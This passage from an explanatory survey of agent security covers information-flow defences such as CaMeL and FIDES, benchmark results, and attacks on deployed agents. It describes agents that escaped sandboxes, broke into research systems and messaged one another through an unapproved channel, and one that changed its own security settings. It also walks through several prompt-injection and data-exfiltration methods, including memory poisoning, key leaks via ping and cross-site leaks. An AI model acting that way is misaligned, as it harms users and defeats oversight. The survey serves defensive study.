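| `address` | The attacker's address | Notes file | Alice, Bob, Carol |
| `summary` | A summary of the notes | Notes file | Alice, Bob, Carol |

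The interpreter blocks the email because the address came from the notes file and is not among Alice's contacts, and because the attacker is not permitted to read the summary. Nobody had to recognise the added line as an attack. But the interpreter would also block an email to Bob's real address if Alice had never saved it, so CaMeL can instead ask the user to approve an unfamiliar address.

CaMeL stands for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", but its "capabilities" are labels on data, like Denning's, rather than the unforgeable references that would have helped Hardy's compiler avoid the confused deputy problem. The labels still help with that problem, because the interpreter can use them to track that Alice asked for an email but someone else may have supplied the address.

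CaMeL gives much less protection if the injected text changes only the content of a message. Suppose Alice types Bob's address herself, and the injected line is an instruction to any model reading the notes to report that the launch is cancelled. The quarantined model writes a false summary, the email meets both of the policy's conditions, and Bob receives it. A stricter policy could also require the message to come from trusted sources, but then the agent could never email a summary of the notes.

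### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model work one step at a time and read any trusted data.

FIDES gives each value an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as the set of people who may read it. It also labels the model's context, meaning everything the model has read so far. When part of a tool's result is less trusted than the context, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. In an email, for example, the model might see the date but not the message. The model may read the variable's contents if necessary, but its context then becomes untrusted, and FIDES will refuse consequential actions such as payments.

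FIDES also lets the planning model get limited information from untrusted text without reading it. Suppose Alice asks the agent to check her last three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to her calendar. The planning model sends the question of whether there is a request to a quarantined model, and FIDES restricts the answer to yes or no. An attacker can change the answer but cannot fit a command into it. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the details in a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading its contents. Costa and colleagues did not evaluate restricted answers because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them.

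### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, travel booking, a bank and the workplace chat service Slack. Attacks consist of text planted in the data to divert the agent. Costa and colleagues ran an ordinary agent and FIDES on GPT-4o, with and without policy checks. The table excludes attacks that they judged the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful. It gives the share of tasks completed when no attack was present.

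| Design | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, checks off | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, checks on | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, checks on | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With its checks on, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, reduced the loss, raising FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, because o1 was better at working with variables.

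The zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Outside a benchmark, someone has to work out in advance which fields an attacker could write to, and an attacker could exploit any field wrongly marked as trusted.

CaMeL was tested with different models, so its results do not show which system is better. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on all 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks, and its policies blocked 26. In the other 22, the policies allowed the plan, but it did not do what the user wanted.

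Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. Turning on the policy checks reduced the number of completed tasks from 32 to 18 out of 48 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 with a second model, MiMo-v2.5. Some of the runs under attack never finished. Among those that did, attackers succeeded in 5 of 622 with the checks off and none of 588 with them on.

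So separating the two models accounted for nearly all of the protection against these attacks. About two-thirds of them needed a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never contain. The policies matter for attacks that succeed without changing the plan, like the false address in the meeting notes. The benchmark's standard attacks are a weak test of how well the policies stop such attacks, because nobody tailored them to CaMeL's plans.

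### A theorem about agents

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and used the proof assistant Lean to prove a security theorem about it, which gives a guarantee that no benchmark score can provide.

The theorem concerns noninterference, which means that changing untrusted inputs cannot change any result labelled trusted, and changing a secret cannot change any result labelled public. Language models choose their words partly at random, so Garby and colleagues had to compare probabilities instead of single results.

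Suppose an agent decides whether to email Bob or Carol, and its decision is labeled "trusted". The agent has also read an untrusted web page.

| Web page | Emails Bob | Emails Carol | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Malicious, first version | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Malicious, second version | 45% | 55% | 0% |

The theorem permits the first malicious page and rules out the second. Untrusted text may stop the agent from finishing, but may not otherwise shift the decision. Let μ₁(x) and μ₂(x) be the probabilities of a trusted result x in two runs that differ only in untrusted input. There must be a single set of values ω(x), adding up to at most 1, such that

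μ₁(x) ≤ ω(x) and μ₂(x) ≤ ω(x) for every x.

For the harmless page and the first malicious page, the harmless page's probabilities serve as ω. For the second malicious page, ω would have to be at least 0.90 for Bob and 0.55 for Carol, which adds up to 1.45.

CaMeL allows some behaviour that this condition forbids. A CaMeL program may email Carol if the notes mention a delay and Bob otherwise, so whoever edits the notes can choose the recipient. LLMbda would label that choice "untrusted", and a tool that requires trusted input would reject it.

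The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during a run, and it applies to the interpreter that actually calls the model. As with seL4, the theorem depends on assumptions. Developers must label the sources correctly and put the right checks in the tools. The tools and data must also be part of the LLMbda program, so the theorem does not yet cover general interaction with outside services.

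### Two leaks in CaMeL

Garby and colleagues also found ways for information to escape CaMeL's labels. One uses an implicit flow, the kind that Denning described in 1976. In this program, the bank balance is secret:

```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000:  tmp = False
if tmp:              rich = False
if rich:             send_email(to=stranger, body="hello")
```

If the balance is above 10,000, the program sets `tmp` to False, and CaMeL labels it secret. The next line does nothing, so `rich` stays True and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `tmp` stays True, `rich` becomes False, and no email goes out. The stranger learns whether the balance is above 10,000, even though `rich`, which decides whether to send the email, is labeled public in both cases. CaMeL misses the leak because it raises a variable's label only when the program changes that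 variable, and here a variable left unchanged also reveals the secret. Denning's compile-time check would catch this because it examines both branches before the program runs.

The other leak comes from retries. When a plan fails, ordinary Python code outside CaMeL's interpreter starts another attempt without carrying over any labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Enough attempts reveal the whole secret, much as a program could leak a key through the load on Lampson's shared machine.

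To use either leak, an attacker would need to influence the program, which the privileged model writes without reading untrusted text. The leaks therefore show that the guarantee is incomplete, but an outsider could not easily exploit them. However, when an attempt fails, CaMeL sends the privileged model an error message, which can depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages to reduce the risk, but without a formal guarantee.

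Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, retries its program on an artificial copy of the world, where all the data is safe, and runs it for real only once it works. It can also endorse a value, which means treating a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted, but it must choose which before it sees any real data. With enforcement on, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and 31 with MiMo-v2.5, while CaMeL with its checks on completed 18 with each model. These figures are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Without endorsement, Randori's total with MiMo-v2.5 fell to 26.

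### When the user says to obey a document

Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori across three models succeeded, both on the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment. The labels correctly marked the payment details as coming from an untrusted file, but the agent had endorsed them because the task required it. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack, but it could not have made a legitimate payment from a file either. The same case defeated CaMeL in its designers' evaluation, and they placed it outside their threat model.

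A related task required the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. The program was fixed before the agent opened the file, as CaMeL requires, but whoever wrote the file could still choose the actions. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policy checks off.

The remaining failures in four information-flow systems are of two kinds. CaMeL and Randori share the payment case. CaMeL, FIDES and a fourth system, Tacit, share a case in which the agent repeats planted text, such as a hotel review, and the benchmark counts this as a successful attack. Garby and colleagues write that the four independent systems ended up with the same failures, and take this as a sign that information-flow defences have reached their limit. Labels cannot prevent either kind of failure without also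 blocking what the user asked for. To stop the payment, an agent would have to judge from the file's wording that something was wrong, so the defence would again depend on a model's judgement.

### Checking the whole plan first

CaMeL checks each tool call just before it happens, so a policy may stop a plan halfway through. In September 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues added a check on the whole plan before any tool runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, takes the plan, which is written as a program, and turns it into a diagram of states and possible next steps. A program called a model checker then explores every path through the diagram to test the plan against a list of rules.

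One of their examples is an agent that helps a company's security team. It may disconnect a computer from the network only after someone has approved this, and it must resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens:

AG(disconnect → approved)
AG(ticket opened → AF(resolved or escalated))

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". A monitor that checks one call at a time could enforce the first rule if it kept a record of past approvals. It could detect a violation of the second rule only when the run ended, because until then the agent might still deal with the ticket. If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns a path that shows how, and the privileged model uses it to revise the plan.

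CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in one test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose rules that CaMeL could not express, so the test shows what kinds of rule CaMeLoT adds, not how often real plans break them. CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies before a plan runs. The other six depend on facts such as who can read a shared file when the agent uses it, so CaMeL still checks them during the run. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan because it ignores the conditions on loops and branches and treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted.

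### Agents that instruct other agents

In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent delegates to others.

The researchers built a system of three CaMeL agents, with no policies beyond CaMeL's separation of the two models. A coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The coordinating and database agents treated the planted text as data and followed their plans. The coordinator then sent the notification agent an instruction like "Send this summary to Julie", followed by the summary, which included the planted text. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request,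 so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to the plan.

Each agent had followed its own rules, but one agent's data lost its label when it became part of another's instructions. The fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries labeled data, which the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read.

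Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and tried 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **12.9%** | **0.2%** | **0.0%** |

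Every attack that succeeded against the individual CaMeL agents relied on data becoming instructions as it passed between agents. Multi-CaMeL avoids the leak through retries because it does not retry failed plans. However, it uses CaMeL's interpreter and so inherits the problem with implicit flows, where the interpreter could fail to detect that an instruction depends on a tool's output.

### Labels that spread

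All of these systems have trouble with labels that spread until they restrict nearly everything. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol may read the meeting notes, and Alice, Carol and Dan may read a budget. If a model reads both and writes a summary, only people allowed to read both sources may receive it:

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Alice, Carol, Dan} = {Alice, Carol}.

The agent can no longer send the summary to Bob, even if it contains nothing from the budget. A model combines everything it reads, so it is safest to assume that every input affected every word. After the agent reads a few more documents, Alice may be the only permitted reader left.

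"Untrusted" labels spread in the same way. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, policy checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 93.3% to 20.0%, largely because one untrusted message made the rest of the conversation untrusted. FIDES slows the spread by hiding such messages, but it still depends on the model's choices. In one task, the user had named the Slack channel to use, but the model requested a list of all channels anyway. The list was untrusted, so the model could not finish the task.

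LLMbda lets a program read a document in a separate conversation and then discard that conversation, which keeps the main one clean. Costa and colleagues point to another method, which finds the messages that influenced a model's answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu et al., 2026) suggests measuring how much each input affects the agent's actions and using graded labels. That could restore some of the agent's usefulness, but a label that is probably right gives a weaker guarantee than one that assumes the worst.

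### Policies for vague requests

Developers cannot write a least-privilege policy in advance for a task that does not exist until a user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a website where programmers manage software projects. Under least privilege, the agent could open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but could not touch anything else in GitLab or the rest of the browser.

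Suppose the user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent now needs to read the discussion but no longer needs to write. Its context may already contain comments from strangers, who should not influence what it is allowed to do next. Clearing the context before deriving a new policy is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

CaMeLoT tries to derive rules from the user's request alone. A model picks requirements from a fixed list, such as "this action must happen" or "only these actions may change anything", and ordinary code turns them into formulas. On AgentDojo, the model identified exactly the right set of required actions in 85 of 97 tasks. Text from anyone else cannot affect the rules, because the model reads only what the user typed. But the model still makes mistakes, and the checker will strictly enforce any wrong rule that results.

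A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" is harder still, since somebody has to define "sensitive" before a program can check it. The system can ask the user when the policy is unclear, but Willison expected that users asked too often would learn to click "OK" without reading the questions. The CaMeL paper also lists this fatigue among the system's limitations.

### Clicks and their meaning

CaMeL and FIDES assume that an agent's tools have clear meanings, such as `send_email`. Many agents instead operate a browser by clicking and typing. A policy that allows clicks at a given screen position is useless, because the same click might post a comment on one page and delete a project on another. Security researchers use the term "semantic gap" for this mismatch between what a monitor observes and what the action means.

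Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that applies policies to the browser's requests to a website instead of the agent's clicks, because the meaning of an action is easier to see in a request. However the agent clicks, the browser must send the website a request before anything on the site changes, and a request to add a comment to issue 745 differs from a request to delete the project. ceLLMate needs information from each website's developers about what the site's requests do. It also needs a policy for each task, and predicting one from the user's words remains an open problem.

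### Usefulness against the guarantee

How much these designs reduce an agent's usefulness depends heavily on the task. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent has to see data before it can choose its steps. Only 5% of the office tasks required this, compared with about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. The steps for "Send Bob a summary of the notes" are the same whatever the notes contain, but the steps for "Do everything on today's to-do list" depend on the list, so a system that fixes its plan in advance can only guess at them.

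CaMeL seems to reduce task success less for stronger models. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it reduced success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced success by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two. These runs used no additional security policies, and adding them would probably have reduced success further.

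But stronger models also resist more attacks without help. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on that test adding CaMeL could only make it less useful. It is fair to ask why CaMeL is needed if the model itself can be improved. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that the benchmark may lack strong adaptive attacks. A fixed plan prevents an injection from adding a tool call, however it is worded, whereas resisting 99.9% of known attacks puts no such limit on what the next one can do.

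Another objection is that a capable enough agent will break out of whatever confines it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to incomplete mediation, since the service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. The diagnosis is fair, but the incident also shows how hard it is to find every path that needs a check.

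The tradeoff is most worthwhile when a mistake would do serious harm and the steps are predictable, such as when an agent files expenses or answers routine customer emails. An agent doing open-ended web research needs to change its plan as it reads, so the better protection may be to give it no private data and no means of payment.

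## Deployed agents measured against the old principles, 2024–2026

The results for CaMeL and similar systems come from tasks and attacks that researchers chose in advance. Security researchers also attack agents in everyday use, as shipped, and publish the attacks that work. These attacks have exposed many places where designers left out the principles of the 1970s or applied them only in part, but they are weaker evidence of what would have happened if the designers had applied the principles fully.

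### Eleven attacks

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on commercial agents and lists the principles each one violated. The list includes least privilege, complete mediation, information flow control and tamper resistance, which was the first of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. It also includes the "human weak link", the principle that designers must allow for people who misconfigure a system or approve things they do not understand.

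The paper finds a violation of information flow in all eleven cases, so the table shows only the other principles.

| Product | What happened | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Private emails leaked through a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (ports) | The agent's files became readable from the internet | Least privilege |
| Devin (secrets) | The agent sent out secret keys | Least privilege |
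| Cursor | The agent leaked secret keys after reading a support ticket | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | The agent leaked secret keys through a network command | Least privilege |
| Claude, operating a computer | A web page led the agent to run a malicious command | Least privilege, human weak link |
| ChatGPT Operator | The agent copied personal details from one website to another | Human weak link |
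| ChatGPT memory | The app sent later conversations to an attacker | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | The agent changed its own security settings | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An attacker took over a user's account | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools | A model's output contained codes that controlled the user's terminal | Complete mediation |

The ChatGPT case involved a feature that saves facts about the user for later conversations. If a user asked the Mac app to read a malicious document or web page, an instruction in it could be saved as a memory. The app then loaded that instruction into every new conversation and, following it, sent what the user wrote to the attacker's server in the address of an invisible image. The attacker needed only one successful injection because the app treated every memory as trusted, whatever its source.

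Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a programmer's own computer. It asked for approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown addresses. This default was sound, but the list of exceptions wrongly included `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable. An instruction in a code file could make the agent read a secret key and, without approval, ping a computer name that contained the key. Looking up that name delivered the key to the attacker. This is close to Lampson's covert channel, since nobody designed name lookups to carry messages.

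Classifying an attack afterwards as a violation of a principle does not show that following the principle would have prevented it. All eleven cases violate the information-flow principle, which is unsurprising because any theft of data is a flow of information that a good policy would forbid. The classification also depends on judgement. The paper's discussion of the ChatGPT case includes least privilege, which its summary table does not list for that case, and its discussion of Cursor includes two principles that the table leaves out.

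The proposed remedy for Amp is to stop the agent from writing to its own settings file, which any operating system can do. For Copilot, the designers would have to list every safe web address, which is impractical. For Operator, asking the user to confirm every page would shift the burden to someone who may lack the expertise or patience, and tracking information through the model remains an open problem. The paper reports similar difficulties with the remedies for all nine cases in its appendix.

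The eleven cases are also not a representative sample. Ten come from the blog of one researcher, J. Rehberger, which is among the paper's listed affiliations. The cases show what a skilled attacker can do to these products, but not how often ordinary users suffer such attacks.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents, which makes it easier to see what a protection achieves. They compare the software around the model to an operating system's kernel, the model to an untrusted user, the agent's tools to system calls, and the model's context to memory.

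The comparison is loosest for skills, the add-ons that teach an agent new tasks. Pirch and colleagues treat them as the equivalent of programs, but a skill mostly describes how to reach a goal rather than giving fixed instructions as a program does. The model chooses which tools to call, so the same skill can lead to different actions from one run to the next. A reviewer who approves a skill therefore knows less about what it will do than one who approves a program.

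The four agents represent different approaches to design:

- OpenClaw offers as many features as possible and has no sandbox by default.
- IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite of the same idea that runs many of its tools in sandboxes.
- Nanobot keeps its central loop under 6,000 lines of code. The researchers turned on its optional sandbox.
- NemoClaw, from the chip company Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container that restricts its access to files and the network.

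Pirch and colleagues installed each agent in a virtual machine and reset the machine before every attack. They used a monitor in the operating system's kernel, rather than the agent's own account, to check whether the forbidden event had taken place, such as a write to a protected file. An attack counted as successful if it worked within three tries. All four agents used the same open model, Qwen3.5. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent.

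| Target of the attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent runs tools | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Protected files, settings and passwords | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
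| **Total** | **16 of 16** | **7 of 12** | **7 of 15** | **11 of 16** |

The most useful comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, because NemoClaw is OpenClaw with a container around it. The container cut successful attacks on protected files, settings and passwords from five to one, which is good evidence that this old technique works on agents. It did not change the separation between users or between skills, because it surrounds the whole agent, and everyone who talks to the agent shares what is inside.

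In one of those attacks, a user asked the agent for a secret that another user had told it. All four agents revealed the secret. An operating system gives each user's programs their own memory, but none of the agents deliberately isolates one task's context from another's. All four also sent messages to strangers on request.

Eleven of the 16 attacks began with a message from someone whose messages the agent already accepted. An owner who lets nobody else contact the agent is less exposed to these attacks, although text planted in a web page might trigger some of the same actions.

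The researchers then changed the model:

| Model | Successful attacks on OpenClaw | Successful attacks on IronClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference to a substantial part of the attacks. That fits the IronClaw results, but on OpenClaw GPT-5.5 stopped 11 of the 16 attacks without any change to the surrounding software, which supports the case for making the model itself more robust. However, to save money, the researchers mostly did not reword the OpenClaw attacks for the new models, and an attacker who did so would probably succeed more often. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to reveal another user's secret on IronClaw, a simple rewording overcame the refusal. GPT-5.5 also looked up the secret but returned only a redacted version.

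### The right tool with the wrong values

Many developers build agents on a framework, a library that takes the model's requests and runs the matching tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examined the public code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. Its "capability gate" is a list of tools that an agent may use, not a capability in Hardy's sense.

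Suppose a shop's agent has a tool for changing the bank account that receives the shop's income, and an injected instruction leads the model to request a switch to the attacker's account. A framework can check that the tool is on the agent's list and that the account number has the right format. None of the three frameworks checked by default whether the shop had approved the account, a weakness they shared with Hardy's compiler.

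Mellafe Zuvic confirmed the problem by sending a fixed malicious request to LangChain, which was connected to a mock payment system. LangChain ran the request, which changed the account. LlamaIndex did the same in a companion test. Developers can add their own checks to these frameworks, so the finding applies to the defaults, not to every product built on them. Stripe also lets a business restrict what an agent's access key can do, and its servers may apply further checks not shown in its public code.

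Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a small program between the model and the tools. It allows a request only if the tool is on the operator's list, restricted values such as account numbers are on an approved list, and any amount of money is within a limit. Some actions also need a unique key so that nobody can repeat them. The operator writes these rules, and no part of them may come from a model, because an attacker who could influence the rules could make them allow the attack.

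Testing exposed a mistake in an early version of ScopeGate. The program refused a payment if

amount > limit.

Computers use a special value called NaN ("not a number") for undefined results, and comparing NaN with anything gives "false". A request to pay NaN dollars was therefore not above the limit, and the program let it through. The corrected version allows a payment only if the amount is a finite number and

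0 ≤ amount ≤ limit.

The second version applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults in a single line of code by listing what to allow. The first version listed what to forbid and missed a case.

After the correction, ScopeGate refused all 48 requests in a fixed set of attacks. A model that saw the reason for each refusal then had 40 tries at getting past the program. It produced 29 unauthorised requests, and ScopeGate refused them all. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate requests. The program's designer ran these tests, and all were small. The approach works better for values that a business can list in advance, such as its own bank account, than for payments to new suppliers.

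The same gap can cause harm without an attacker. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym reservation agent whose permissions specified which part of the booking service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on.

Cheaper models tend to make unauthorised requests more often. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that the 12 cheaper ones attempted the attacker's action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 leading models. Businesses that handle many routine requests have a reason to choose cheaper models, so figures for the leading ones may understate the risk in practice.

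### Browser agents and the walls between websites

Web browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents a script from one site from reading a user's data on another, even if both pages are open. In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that AI agents built into browsers undo this separation.

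A browser agent reads pages from different sites into a single context. When it opens a page, the browser sends the user's login cookies for that site. A malicious page can instruct the agent to open another site where the user has an account and pass on what it finds there. The same-origin policy does not prevent this, because the agent carries the information between sites and the policy applies only to scripts.

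Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which one website makes the browser send a request to another using the visitor's login. The browser was a confused deputy then, and web developers spent years building defences. Trail of Bits proposes extending one of them, the same-origin policy, to agents by keeping a list of the origins (roughly, the sites and files) whose content is in the agent's context:

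- With no origins on the list, the agent may contact any site.
- With one, it may contact only that site.
- With two or more, it may not contact any, because nobody can tell which one influenced the model.

If Alice asks for a summary of her bank statement, the bank's site becomes the only origin on the list, so the agent cannot send her balance anywhere else. This is a very simple form of FIDES's labels, and it is similarly restrictive. An agent comparing prices at two shops could not open the second shop's site after reading the first. If Alice attached two files, the agent could not make any requests.

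The rule also gives no protection within a site. In one test, Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked for a summary of recent messages, the agent collected the names of the user's contacts. If it had a tool for using the page, it could send those names back through Instagram's chat. The malicious message, the contacts and the chat all belong to one origin, so the rule would allow the leak.

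A stricter alternative is to run the agent in a separate browser with none of the user's logins. That would protect the user's accounts but make the agent much less useful. Trail of Bits did not name the products it tested, because their makers declined to take part in coordinated disclosure, so outsiders cannot easily check which have since improved.

### Asking the user

When designers cannot decide in advance whether an action is safe, they often have the agent ask the user. Claude Code originally read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. Users showed signs of fatigue within weeks, as those who saw more requests paid less attention to each.

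The 93% approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. A better measure of carelessness would be how often users approve harmful requests. The approval rate does show how rarely users have reason to refuse, and it is hard to stay alert for a rare event among many routine ones.

Anthropic's first response was to add a sandbox in which the agent could change files in the project's folder without asking permission but had no network access by default. This cut the number of permission requests by 84%. Anthropic later added a mode in which a model approves the safer actions. That mode catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

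Experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble. Watching for trouble requires enough expertise to recognise it, and becomes harder when one person supervises several agents. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, so people who don't program might do worse. All these figures come from one company's records of its own product.

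Attackers sometimes target the person giving approval. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request to run a prompt. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction for Claude to send the employee's cloud login keys to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 repeats. Keeping the keys out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing request would have helped, but better separation of instructions from data would not, because the instruction came from the user.

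Anthropic did not expect users of Cowork, its agent for office work, to judge computer commands, so it ran the agent in a virtual machine that could access only the folders a user had chosen and connect only to approved addresses. This design fits Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability better than a stream of technical questions would, because choosing a folder is a decision most people understand.

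But a fixed limit can be wrong too. Cowork's approved addresses included Anthropic's own servers, which Cowork needed to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain an attacker's access key for those servers and an instruction to use it. The agent then uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account, and the monitor let them through because the destination was on the approved list.

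Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority describes the mistake well. The agent had permission to contact one address, which gave it authority to do everything the servers at that address would do for anyone with a key. Anthropic fixed the problem by letting through only requests that carry the session's own credential.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In these cases, an outsider directed the agent or the agent made an ordinary mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in internal cybersecurity tests escaped their sandboxes and broke into some of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The shared download service left a gap in mediation. Information flow control also failed, because agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages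 through an unapproved channel. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used it.

### Can any enclosure hold a capable agent?

The incident strengthened the old worry that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this worry seriously and cites *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, a 2026 essay by Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University.

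Virtual machines, the usual choice for a strong sandbox, provide some evidence for the objection. Trail of Bits concluded from tests with GPT 5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine will not contain an agent skilled at hacking, according to a report quoted in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026). Even a seemingly harmless feature such as a display adds code that the agent can attack. An ordinary virtual machine is too large for the complete analysis that Anderson required.

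Green, quoted in Willison (2026), also points out that the agents influenced one another even though each had its own sandbox. Personal agents that share email, chat or documents could also influence one another, and a malicious instruction might then spread between them like a computer worm. Agents on Moltbook already read one another's posts. A company can remove an unnecessary shared service from a test, but an agent whose job is to answer email has to receive it.

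*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the July sandboxes applied the principles incompletely. Besides the failures of mediation and information flow, the sandboxes violated least privilege, because access meant for downloading software let the agents make arbitrary internet requests. On this view, the incident shows that enforcement needs to be better, not that it is futile.

The paper adds that explicit rules have advantages over training. People can read the rules and check them against a specification. They can also tighten a rule without losing earlier protection, as long as the enforcement works. For example, if an operator removes an address from an approved list, every address that was already blocked stays blocked. Retraining a model to resist one attack doesn't guarantee that it will still resist others.

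But this diagnosis would fit any escape, because an agent can only get out if some action gets past the checks, and somebody can call that incomplete mediation afterwards. The reply therefore doesn't settle whether people can build an enclosure without such gaps, or how they would know they had.

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the incident, but the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws. As with the tiger teams of the 1970s, failed attacks had proved little about whether the system was secure. A proof like seL4's would be much stronger evidence, but seL4 is a small kernel, and the service that failed in July was a large, general-purpose product. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that complete enforcement is difficult to build and validate when containment depends on such services.

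A simpler design might avoid some of the difficulty. If OpenAI had given each agent a fixed, read-only copy of the software it was likely to need, the agents would not have needed the shared service. But an agent could not then install anything its developers had failed to anticipate. That might be acceptable in a security test, but less so for a programmer's everyday assistant.

Better hacking skills can also help the defender. OpenAI is now investing in using its own models to test its sandboxes continuously. A defender who finds a flaw first can close it, but an agent needs only one flaw that the defender missed to escape. Neither the paper's reply nor the July incident shows which side gains more as models improve.

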